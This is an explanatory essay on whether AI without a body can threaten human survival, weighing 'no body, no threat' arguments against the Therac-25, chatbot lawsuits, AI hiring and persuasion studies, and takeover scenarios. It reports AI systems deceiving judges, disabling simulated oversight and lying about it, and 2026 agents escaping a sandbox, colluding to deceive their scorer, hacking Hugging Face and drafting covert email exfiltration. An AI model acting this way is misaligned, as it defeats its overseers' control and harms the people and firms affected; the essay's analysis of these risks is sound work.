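# Whether AI can threaten human survival without a body, and how the danger compares with nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens

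## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing, planning or programming. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the fear that machines could overpower their makers to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control. For decades film-makers gave the idea more attention than academics did, until the 2010s, when neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, began to master games, speech and face recognition.

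People disagree about whether AI can endanger humanity's survival through software alone. They also disagree about whether this danger is larger or smaller than those from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens, which are germs that someone has deliberately altered or built.

Sceptics doubt that software alone could threaten human survival. A digital-only system can only send and receive data, and data harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it. They infer that a catastrophe would always depend on people who could refuse to take part. Their opponents reply that people and machines constantly act on data, usually without checking where it came from.

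Ranking AI against the other dangers is also difficult because they may overlap. If AI could kill on a vast scale only by helping to start a nuclear war or a pandemic, listing the dangers separately would count some deaths twice. A "larger" danger can also mean one that is more likely, more deadly or harder to recover from, and the same danger can rank first on one of these measures and last on another.

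### The statement of May 2023

The comparison reached a wide public through the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call on the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories from fields that study the other dangers included the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Roose (2023),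 in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed when the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went out.

The sentence shows that many people who know the technology well took the possibility seriously. It gives no argument, mechanism, date or probability. The word "alongside" puts the risk on the same list of priorities as the others, which is a weaker claim than equal danger, although the Center's own headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" and Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The sentence doesn't mention climate change, even though people who study it signed. It also mentions only extinction, while much of the argument since has been about other outcomes.

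### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to decide its own future. Most scholars use a similarly broad definition, and Vold and Harris found only one writer who confined the term to extinction. They also report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from merely global catastrophes by scope (how many people are affected, including future generations) and severity (how badly they are affected). An existential catastrophe is at the extreme of both, so a large pandemic can be global and terrible without being existential.

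*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophe into three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions but spared a few villages would not qualify. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the institutions and industry that sustain large societies. A collapse is not irreversible if survivors keep, or can regain, enough capacity for a viable future, even if they never rebuild today's world. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps numerous and prosperous, but with no real influence over the course of civilisation and no realistic way to regain it. For example, parliaments might still meet and vote while automated systems made every important decision.

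These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Suppose an AI-run attack cut off a whole continent's electricity for a year. Hospitals and water pumps would fail, and an enormous number of people could die. The attack would prove that AI can cause mass death, but not that it can cause extinction, which would require killing the farmers and fishermen of the other continents too. It would provide little evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild with help from abroad, and none about whether people were losing their say over AI in places that still had electricity.

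Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, kept to this distinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which misdates the 2023 statement to 2024. His team asked only whether AI could kill every human, and set societal collapse aside. That is a legitimate question, and a hard one to answer yes to. But a finding that some people would survive a given attack offers no reassurance about the conditions they would face afterwards.

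Showing that a collapse would be permanent is even harder. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse therefore needs to explain both the disaster and what would prevent recovery.

A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Let *c* be the chance that AI brings about a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *q* the chance that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids all three existential outcomes, and *d* the chance that one of those outcomes arrives without any such catastrophe. The total chance of an existential outcome is then

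*c* × (1 − *q*) + *d*

Sienicki and Sienicki derive this sum using different letters and put no numbers into it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if two people agree that *c* is 10 per cent, but one thinks *q* is 95 per cent and the other thinks it is 50, the first term is 0.5 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other. Their estimates differ tenfold because they disagree about how well people survive disasters, not about AI. Someone who fears a slow and bloodless loss of influence is counting that risk in *d*, and no study of power cuts or germs will change that estimate much.

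Public debate often blurs the difference between human extinction and other catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that people in the industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some of them mean extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### What an AI system is

The AI in this dispute is, physically, a very long list of numbers and the computers that do calculations with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the core of an AI system, called a model, as layers of simple processing units. The numbers are called weights, and most of them set the strength of a connection between two units. In training, a developer's computers pass huge quantities of text,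 images or other data through the layers and adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question, which is one reason developers cannot fully predict how it will behave.

A stored model does nothing until it runs on computer chips. The leading models run on racks of specialised processors in data centres, which are large collections of networked, high-power servers that users reach over the internet. Data centres need electricity and cooling around the clock. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a model's weights are a file, which can be stored on many machines at once.

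An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. Software around the model treats part of the model's output as a command, such as an instruction to open a web page, run a program or send an email. The software carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next command. An agent with a bank login can move money, and one with credentials for a cloud computing service can rent more computers and start more programs on them.

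What an AI agent can affect depends on what it is connected to as well as how skilled it is. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of the setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the agent can reach, and what its operators have authorised it to do. The same model could do more harm in the control software of an electricity grid than in a customer-service chat window.

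### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Misaligned AI is AI whose aims in practice differ from those its makers or users intended. "Aims" here means a pattern in what the system does and doesn't imply consciousness or ill will. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Sometimes the training target is a poor measure of what people want. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to improve an AI's answers, and the AI got better at convincing the human judges that its answers were correct, though they were no more accurate than before. In other cases the target is right but the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

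Both examples are harmless, and most misalignment so far has been a nuisance. Misalignment becomes dangerous when combined with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity need not come from misalignment, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI to escape oversight.

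Experts define loss of control differently, which explains some of the contradictory headlines of 2026. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press notice from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The United Nations General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 experts. An agent that escaped its restrictions for a weekend before engineers shut it down could meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one. Under either definition, a loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and reaches far beyond one company's computers.

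### AI in late 2026

AI systems now do much of the programming at the companies that build them, though none yet designs its successors without human help. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of its merged code, a figure that Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeated in late November. The same article cites reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their most advanced unreleased models are safe to release.

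In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not dependably get past the identity checks that guard rented computing power. In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or was detected. Experts disagreed about the future. Some found human extinction plausible, while others held that AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

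That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and later events have challenged it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Investigators found that the agents had traded information through an unapproved message channel and worked together on ways to deceive or alter the program that scored them, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI slip out of control and destroy humanity?"). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 statement, said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He called such events "significant loss of control", according to the Hindustan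 Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The United Nations panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in this incident, in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. It is not wholly independent of the other sources, because Bengio co-chairs it, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and signed the 2023 statement. The July incident undercuts what the February assessment said about how poorly agents sustain a complicated effort, but not the central part of that assessment, because people regained control within days or weeks. *Lianhe Zaobao* also distinguishes a single intrusion from a system that could hold resources for a long time and stop people from intervening.

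On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident, in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in lectures that month that the July attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. 80,000 Hours published the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said the agents mainly lacked two traits, a tendency to treat humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over fully. He thinks a swarm of agents with both traits could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

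## What "digital-only" and "direct" can mean

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted only on computers. A sceptic can accept every detail of the break-in and still argue that AI is dangerous only through physical infrastructure, meaning the power stations, factories, weapons and laboratories that people own and run. People use that argument to make at least three different claims.

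The claim that a digital-only AI cannot kill directly sometimes means that every route from an AI to a death includes a physical link. This is true of every killer, because a person dies only when something reaches the body or something the body needs stops reaching it. A general who orders a bombardment by radio may never touch a shell, but he is still dangerous because gunners carry out his order.

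Sometimes it means that an AI cannot kill unless it owns or commands a body, such as a robot or a drone, and this is the claim in dispute.

"Digital-only" can also mean that AI needs infrastructure to exist. At present it does, since people make its chips and power its data centres. This doesn't prevent AI from causing harm, just as needing oxygen doesn't prevent a person from killing someone. An AI's need for electricity matters mainly because it affects whether the AI could outlast the people who supply it, and whether they could stop it.

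Two of the three claims are true, which can make the disputed one seem plausible too. For example, when one person doubts that AI needs a body, another may respond by defending the claim that it needs electricity.

### The "no body, no threat" argument

Set out step by step, the case for the disputed claim has four premises:

1. An AI is software.
2. Software changes only data.
3. Killing someone requires a physical change.
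4. A physical change requires a machine that the AI controls.

If the premises were true, an AI that controls no machine could not kill anyone. This conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 serve to make premise 4 look obvious, because if software cannot move matter, something else must move it. But they don't establish that a machine must do this, or that the AI must control whatever does.

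*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, from Reason magazine, makes a careful version of this argument. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that this definition settles the question in advance, because understanding and acting are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't drive the car. Steering also takes "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals". (An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a valve, motor or switch.) Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, predict the next element in a sequence, so the reviewer thinks they "have no ability to act in the world".

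The reviewer accepts that software can do harm, and lists cybersecurity and misuse among the real risks. The point about prediction is also partly right, since a model affects nothing if nobody reads its output and no program carries it out. But Google Maps is an odd example, because drivers follow its directions even though it can't steer, so a wrong prediction puts cars on the wrong road.

The reviewer's answer about agents is weaker. The reviewer grants that companies build agents from language models, but says engineers craft the parts that set goals, plan and execute, using traditional methods that people can interpret. Engineers do write the software that carries out an agent's commands, but the trained model usually chooses those commands. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two research designs from 2023 that work this way. Toolformer trains a model to select which outside programs to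 call, such as a calculator or a calendar, and ReAct has a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations of the results. Both show that the trained network, rather than the hand-written code around it, can choose the action, though neither demonstrates reliable operation of unfamiliar equipment.

The premise that "an AI is software" is true by definition of a digital-only system, but not of AI in general. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that perceive the physical world and act in it, including robots that deliver packages or patrol public spaces. These systems combine the bodies of older industrial robots, which had little autonomy, with the autonomy of software agents, which have no bodies. By 2025 such robots had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context, although the hardware lagged behind the AI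 models.

Changing data is a physical change, so the claim that "software changes only data" is weaker than it sounds. A stored digit can be an electric charge, and a message can be a varying voltage or a pulse of light. These changes are tiny, and their effect depends on the equipment that receives them. A signal that lights pixels on a screen is of the same kind as one that opens a motorised valve. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, changed only data in this sense. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that being able to describe an action in text does not give a model the power to perform it. A model with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly, however capable it is.

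Killing a person requires a physical change, but that change can be the loss of something that was keeping them alive. If a program that manages a clinic's insulin orders deletes one, the insulin doesn't arrive, and patients who depend on it could die. Societies that rely on software to run pumps, deliveries and hospital equipment create many situations in which inaction would be enough to kill.

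The remaining premise is about a machine that the AI controls. "Controls" could mean that the AI owns the machine, has permission to operate it, or can in practice make it act. These differ because a system's technical access can exceed its formal permission, and the system can also influence the person who holds the permission. The argument seems strong only if it switches between the narrowest meaning and the broadest. If "controls" means owns, the premise is false, because Stuxnet ran on its target's own equipment. If it covers everything an AI can cause to move, including people, the premise is true, but the conclusion is only that an AI with no influence on anything cannot kill anyone.

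"Digital-only" is also ambiguous. It can describe a system that has no machine of its own but is connected to thousands of other people's machines and has a million human readers. In a much stronger sense, it describes a system with no connections and no readers. Such a system would be almost harmless, but companies don't sell systems like this because they would be useless.

### Two meanings of "direct"

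A defender might concede that software can kill but say that it cannot do so *directly*. Perlo and colleagues write that virtual AI applications, their term for AI without a body, can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". Directness here depends on how many steps lie between the system and the injury. A robot can swing its arm into a passer-by before anyone could review the decision, whereas a technician who is asked by email to swing the arm has a chance to object. So Perlo and colleagues are right that embodied systems can more easily cause immediate damage.

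Vold and Harris use "direct" differently, following earlier work by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A catastrophe causes extinction directly if it kills everyone itself, and indirectly if it removes humanity's ability to go on flourishing over a longer period. A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet would cause extinction directly. Nuclear war would more probably do so indirectly. The explosions would kill many people, and ruined land and scarcity might kill the survivors over the following years. Vold and Harris consider direct extinction by AI even less probable than indirect extinction.

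A single event can be direct in one sense and indirect in the other. If an AI deceived someone into releasing a germ that killed everyone, the AI's role would be indirect by the number of steps, but the extinction would be direct in Vold and Harris's sense. A robot killing its owner would be as direct as possible by the number of steps but would not threaten the species. So "AI cannot directly cause extinction" may be correct in either sense, but we can't judge how serious the danger is from that alone.

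### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada, killing some of them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also blocked most of them. A rotating turntable moved the right parts into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the filter out of position, the patient received an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. The manufacturer,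 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25.

In Marietta, Georgia, a woman received one or two doses that the hospital's physicist later estimated at 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. In Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard procedure and pressed the key to proceed, repeating this after each pause until the machine locked itself after the fifth. A company technician estimated that the patient received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, although the manufacturer blamed a switch.

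In the Therac-25 cases, the physical link was the radiation beam, which software aimed and regulated. A hospital owned the machine, and an operator set off the beam without knowing what it would do. A single programmer wrote the code by hand, with no AI involved, and the code had no aims. This makes the cases more useful here, because they show that software can be lethal without the qualities people fear in machine minds. They don't show what software could do without a machine to control, since the Therac-25 software controlled one.

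### Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

Several lawsuits filed in 2026 concern deaths in which the software controlled no equipment. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February, sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop her anti-seizure medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors, according to Khaama Press's *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*. The medical examiner classified her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a known complication of the condition, and no court has established that stopping the medication contributed. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*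 (2026).

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, also sued OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had begun reading Stoic philosophy, and the family says that over three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about death. He brought up ending his life in a conversation with ChatGPT 23 days before he died, and they allege that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*, which covers a Canadian mother's claim, describes "mounting litigation" of this kind.

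These are allegations by grieving families and their lawyers, and causation is hard to prove in both kinds of case. A person with epilepsy can die suddenly without having changed her medication, and a suicide rarely has one cause. But if every allegation were true, the physical harm would have come through the user's own actions, and the machine would only have displayed text. The user controlled those actions in the ordinary sense, while the chatbot's output shaped what the user believed about them. The premise that an AI must control a machine to cause physical change would then be false.

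The cases would still be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Each involves one person who had chosen to confide in a chatbot, often over weeks or months. Billions of people would not all do that, and many have never used one.

### A market crash and a hired courier

The terms are harder to apply to an imagined market crash. Suppose that many banks run trading programs built on the same model, and some piece of news causes all of them to sell at once. The immediate damage would be to account balances. Sienicki and Sienicki outline how such a shock could spread, with financial instability restricting production, logistics failures creating shortages, and communication problems slowing the response. If people eventually died, it would be because factories stood idle, medicines went undelivered and fields went unplanted. Those failures would come from thousands of managers cutting costs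 for sensible reasons, with no one in control of the whole process. The trading programs could all have stopped running by then. With so many steps between the trades and the deaths, governments would also have many chances to intervene, for instance by halting trading or paying for food and medicine themselves.

Suppose an AI agent with a payment account hires a courier to carry a sealed parcel with dangerous contents. The courier is an intermediary, a person through whom an AI's output becomes a physical act. He controls every movement of the parcel, but he doesn't know it is dangerous, so he has no reason to refuse. This weakens the reply that AI needs the help of people who could always say no, because people won't refuse over a danger they don't recognise.

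Someone other than the courier had to make or obtain the contents and pack them, and it is much harder to keep that person ignorant. How readily AI systems can hire and persuade people is an empirical question, but a plan that depends on deceiving many helpers is clearly more likely to fail than one that depends on deceiving a few.

### Who or what drives the harm

Locating the physical link doesn't identify the cause. The parcel would travel the same road whether the agent had picked the target or a human murderer had told it what to do. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide AI-related risk by what drives it:

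- **AI-driven harm** results largely from the system's own sequence of decisions, for instance because it is misaligned.
- **AI-enabled harm** begins with a person who wants to do damage and uses AI to do it better. The system may be following its instructions perfectly.
- **Sociotechnical harm** arises from the way people, institutions and technology interact, without a malicious user or a misaligned system. Organisational failure belongs here.

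The categories overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't present them as a complete list. They are useful because they separate cases that need different remedies. Making an AI more obedient would help if the courier's employer were a misaligned agent, but not if the employer were a murderer, who benefits from an obedient AI.

The Therac-25 accidents are a detailed example of organisational failure. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. After the Hamilton overdose, the company could not reproduce the fault, yet it claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a coding error alone, because virtually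 all complex software contains other errors and safety depends on the whole system around it.

The imagined market crash is sociotechnical too, since no program in it needs to malfunction. The chatbot deaths are harder to classify. The user is the victim, so they don't fit the pattern of a malicious person with a powerful tool. Some plaintiffs blame the company. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the allegation in the Habib case that OpenAI designed the platform to maximise engagement and gave it insufficient safeguards. If that is true, the harm is largely organisational. Calling it AI-driven would require evidence that the system's part in the conversations went beyond what its design and the user's questions explain.

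Whether a system has a body is separate from whether the harm is AI-enabled or AI-driven. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people got past the safeguards of commercially available AI-controlled robots using the same kinds of trick that work on chatbots. The harm done by a robot hijacked this way is AI-enabled, even though the robot has a body. An agent that pursued a misaligned goal entirely by email would cause AI-driven harm without having a body.

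### Guarding the physical link

The "no body" argument doesn't prove that software can't kill, but it is partly right. A digital-only system has to act through something that belongs to someone else, and the owner can guard it. The best evidence comes from the Therac-20. Its software contained the same error that investigators later found behind the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that it injured nobody because hardware interlocks blocked the error's effect. The interlocks worked without anyone having to fix the software or know that it was faulty.

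Guards of this kind cost money and have to be installed before something goes wrong. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that a system independent of the computer check the turntable's position. The manufacturer did not install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses came afterwards. A physical guard also may not stay independent. *The Therac-25*, a retrospective Leveson wrote thirty years later, observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An attacker or a faulty program that can reach the machine may then be able to reach its guard too.

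A beam is also much easier to guard than a person, because engineers can specify the safe positions of a turntable, whereas no device can sort every harmful sentence from a harmless one. When the link is a person, the usual safeguard is to require someone's approval. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this works only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice. The Therac-25 operators had little of this information. The manual did not explain the error codes, and a therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate faults. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the warnings, and that her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

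## How software without a body acts through people and machines

An AI without a body has to find people who will act for it or machines that will take its commands. Some writers think it could find enough of them to defeat humanity, though they disagree about what that would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI far cleverer than any person, which might need only a few helpers. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people would be enough if there were very many of them.

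### Two ways to overpower humanity

In *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with AI. Kraus (2025) summarises their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Switches in a computer chip flip far faster than brain cells fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also hold more in memory, copy itself within minutes and discover strategies that depend on science people don't yet have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

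*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* in the book's online supplement argues that an AI with access to users or the internet could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to help it. It could also do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer, and take control of robots by breaking into them or deceiving the people in charge of them.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky leaves aside whether AIs would ever want to attack. He supposes that people keep building AIs with human-like planning and research skills, and that these AIs work together to overthrow humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes each AI can do only what a person working remotely could do, so his argument depends heavily on how many AIs there could be.

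### How many copies could run

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Once training ends, the developer still has the computers, and can use them to run copies. Let *C* be the number of arithmetic operations that training took, and *r* the number per second that one running copy needs. The same amount of computing then provides

*C* ÷ *r* seconds of running time.

Karnofsky sets *C* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, or enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. A copy can run all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 300 million copies would match the hours of about 1.3 billion employees.

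Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a transformative AI would need. The report sets bounds and doesn't literally predict a single AI system trained in one huge run, but Karnofsky reads it that way to keep the example simple. He assumes the system arrives around 2036. He uses a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for the computing needed to run it, and ten times her central estimate of the computing that would be available by then to train it. He says her central assumptions would produce even more copies, but at a later date.

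The result is only as accurate as the ratio between the two numbers. If each copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies. If training also took a tenth of the computing, there would be 3 million, which is still more than ten times the staff of Google. So the conclusion that one developer could run a very large workforce holds even if these estimates are far off, but the comparison with the world's population doesn't.

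Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, until there are billions of copies. He supposes that each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or financial trader. Each wouldn't necessarily earn such a person's salary, because hundreds of millions of new programmers would push down the price of programming. The calculation also leaves out how work done on a computer becomes force in the physical world, which requires the channels that Yudkowsky and Soares list.

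### Paying people

AI agents have already hired people. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo opened early in 2026, lets an agent search for workers by place, skill and price, assign one of them a task and pay in cryptocurrency, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. One early advertisement offered $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place. Another asked for someone to collect a registered package from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver more beer when it ran low.

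So far there have been many more willing workers than agents with work to offer. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gave the site's early totals as 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that by July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, including the article's author, who had joined mostly out of curiosity. All these totals come from the platform. Qazinform reported that some jobs attracted several applicants and still went undone, and that people, rather than agents, often seemed to be setting up the tasks. The site is good evidence that people will offer to work for software, but weaker evidence that software seeks them out on its own.

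The company Andon Labs gives AI agents businesses to run. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a shop with a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired two people. At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent filled a barista's job by screening résumés, interviewing candidates by phone and making offers, Fortune (2026) reported.

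The agents relied on people at several points. Fortune noted that the shop workers' legal employer is Andon Labs. Moneywise reported that the company's founders signed the lease and that its staff approve significant purchases. *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, published by MENA Startup Digest, reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning when it reviewed an employee's attendance. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, whose staff then checked the decision and carried it out.

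The agents also made mistakes that could easily ruin a secret plan. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shop in San Francisco and claimed to have signed the lease itself. The Stockholm agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to the company's account, which Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Better models may stop making such errors. But in these experiments AI recruited people for ordinary, legal jobs with a real company behind the offer, and even then one of the two people Luna hired told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams. It is still an assumption that an agent without such backing could recruit people for something harmful.

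According to an article in JURIST, no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so contract and labour law do not provide for one as an employer. A human employer who sends a courier on a criminal errand risks prison. If an AI agent sent the courier, it would face no such risk, and investigators would have to look for whoever set it running.

### Persuading people

Software can get people's help by paying them or by persuading them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans for each in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median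 conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems beat every group of people, as these results from Hackenburg and colleagues show. The figures are percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
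| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of research, and they could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

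The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

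In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with participants who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

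Most of the persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

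These were paid volunteers typing to strangers about ordinary politics, and the most anyone could give up was £1 to a children's charity. Helping to hurt people is different because it goes against the helper's conscience and can lead to prison. The researchers also caution that an AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade, and that although it persuaded better than strangers did, it may not persuade better than people the listener already trusts.

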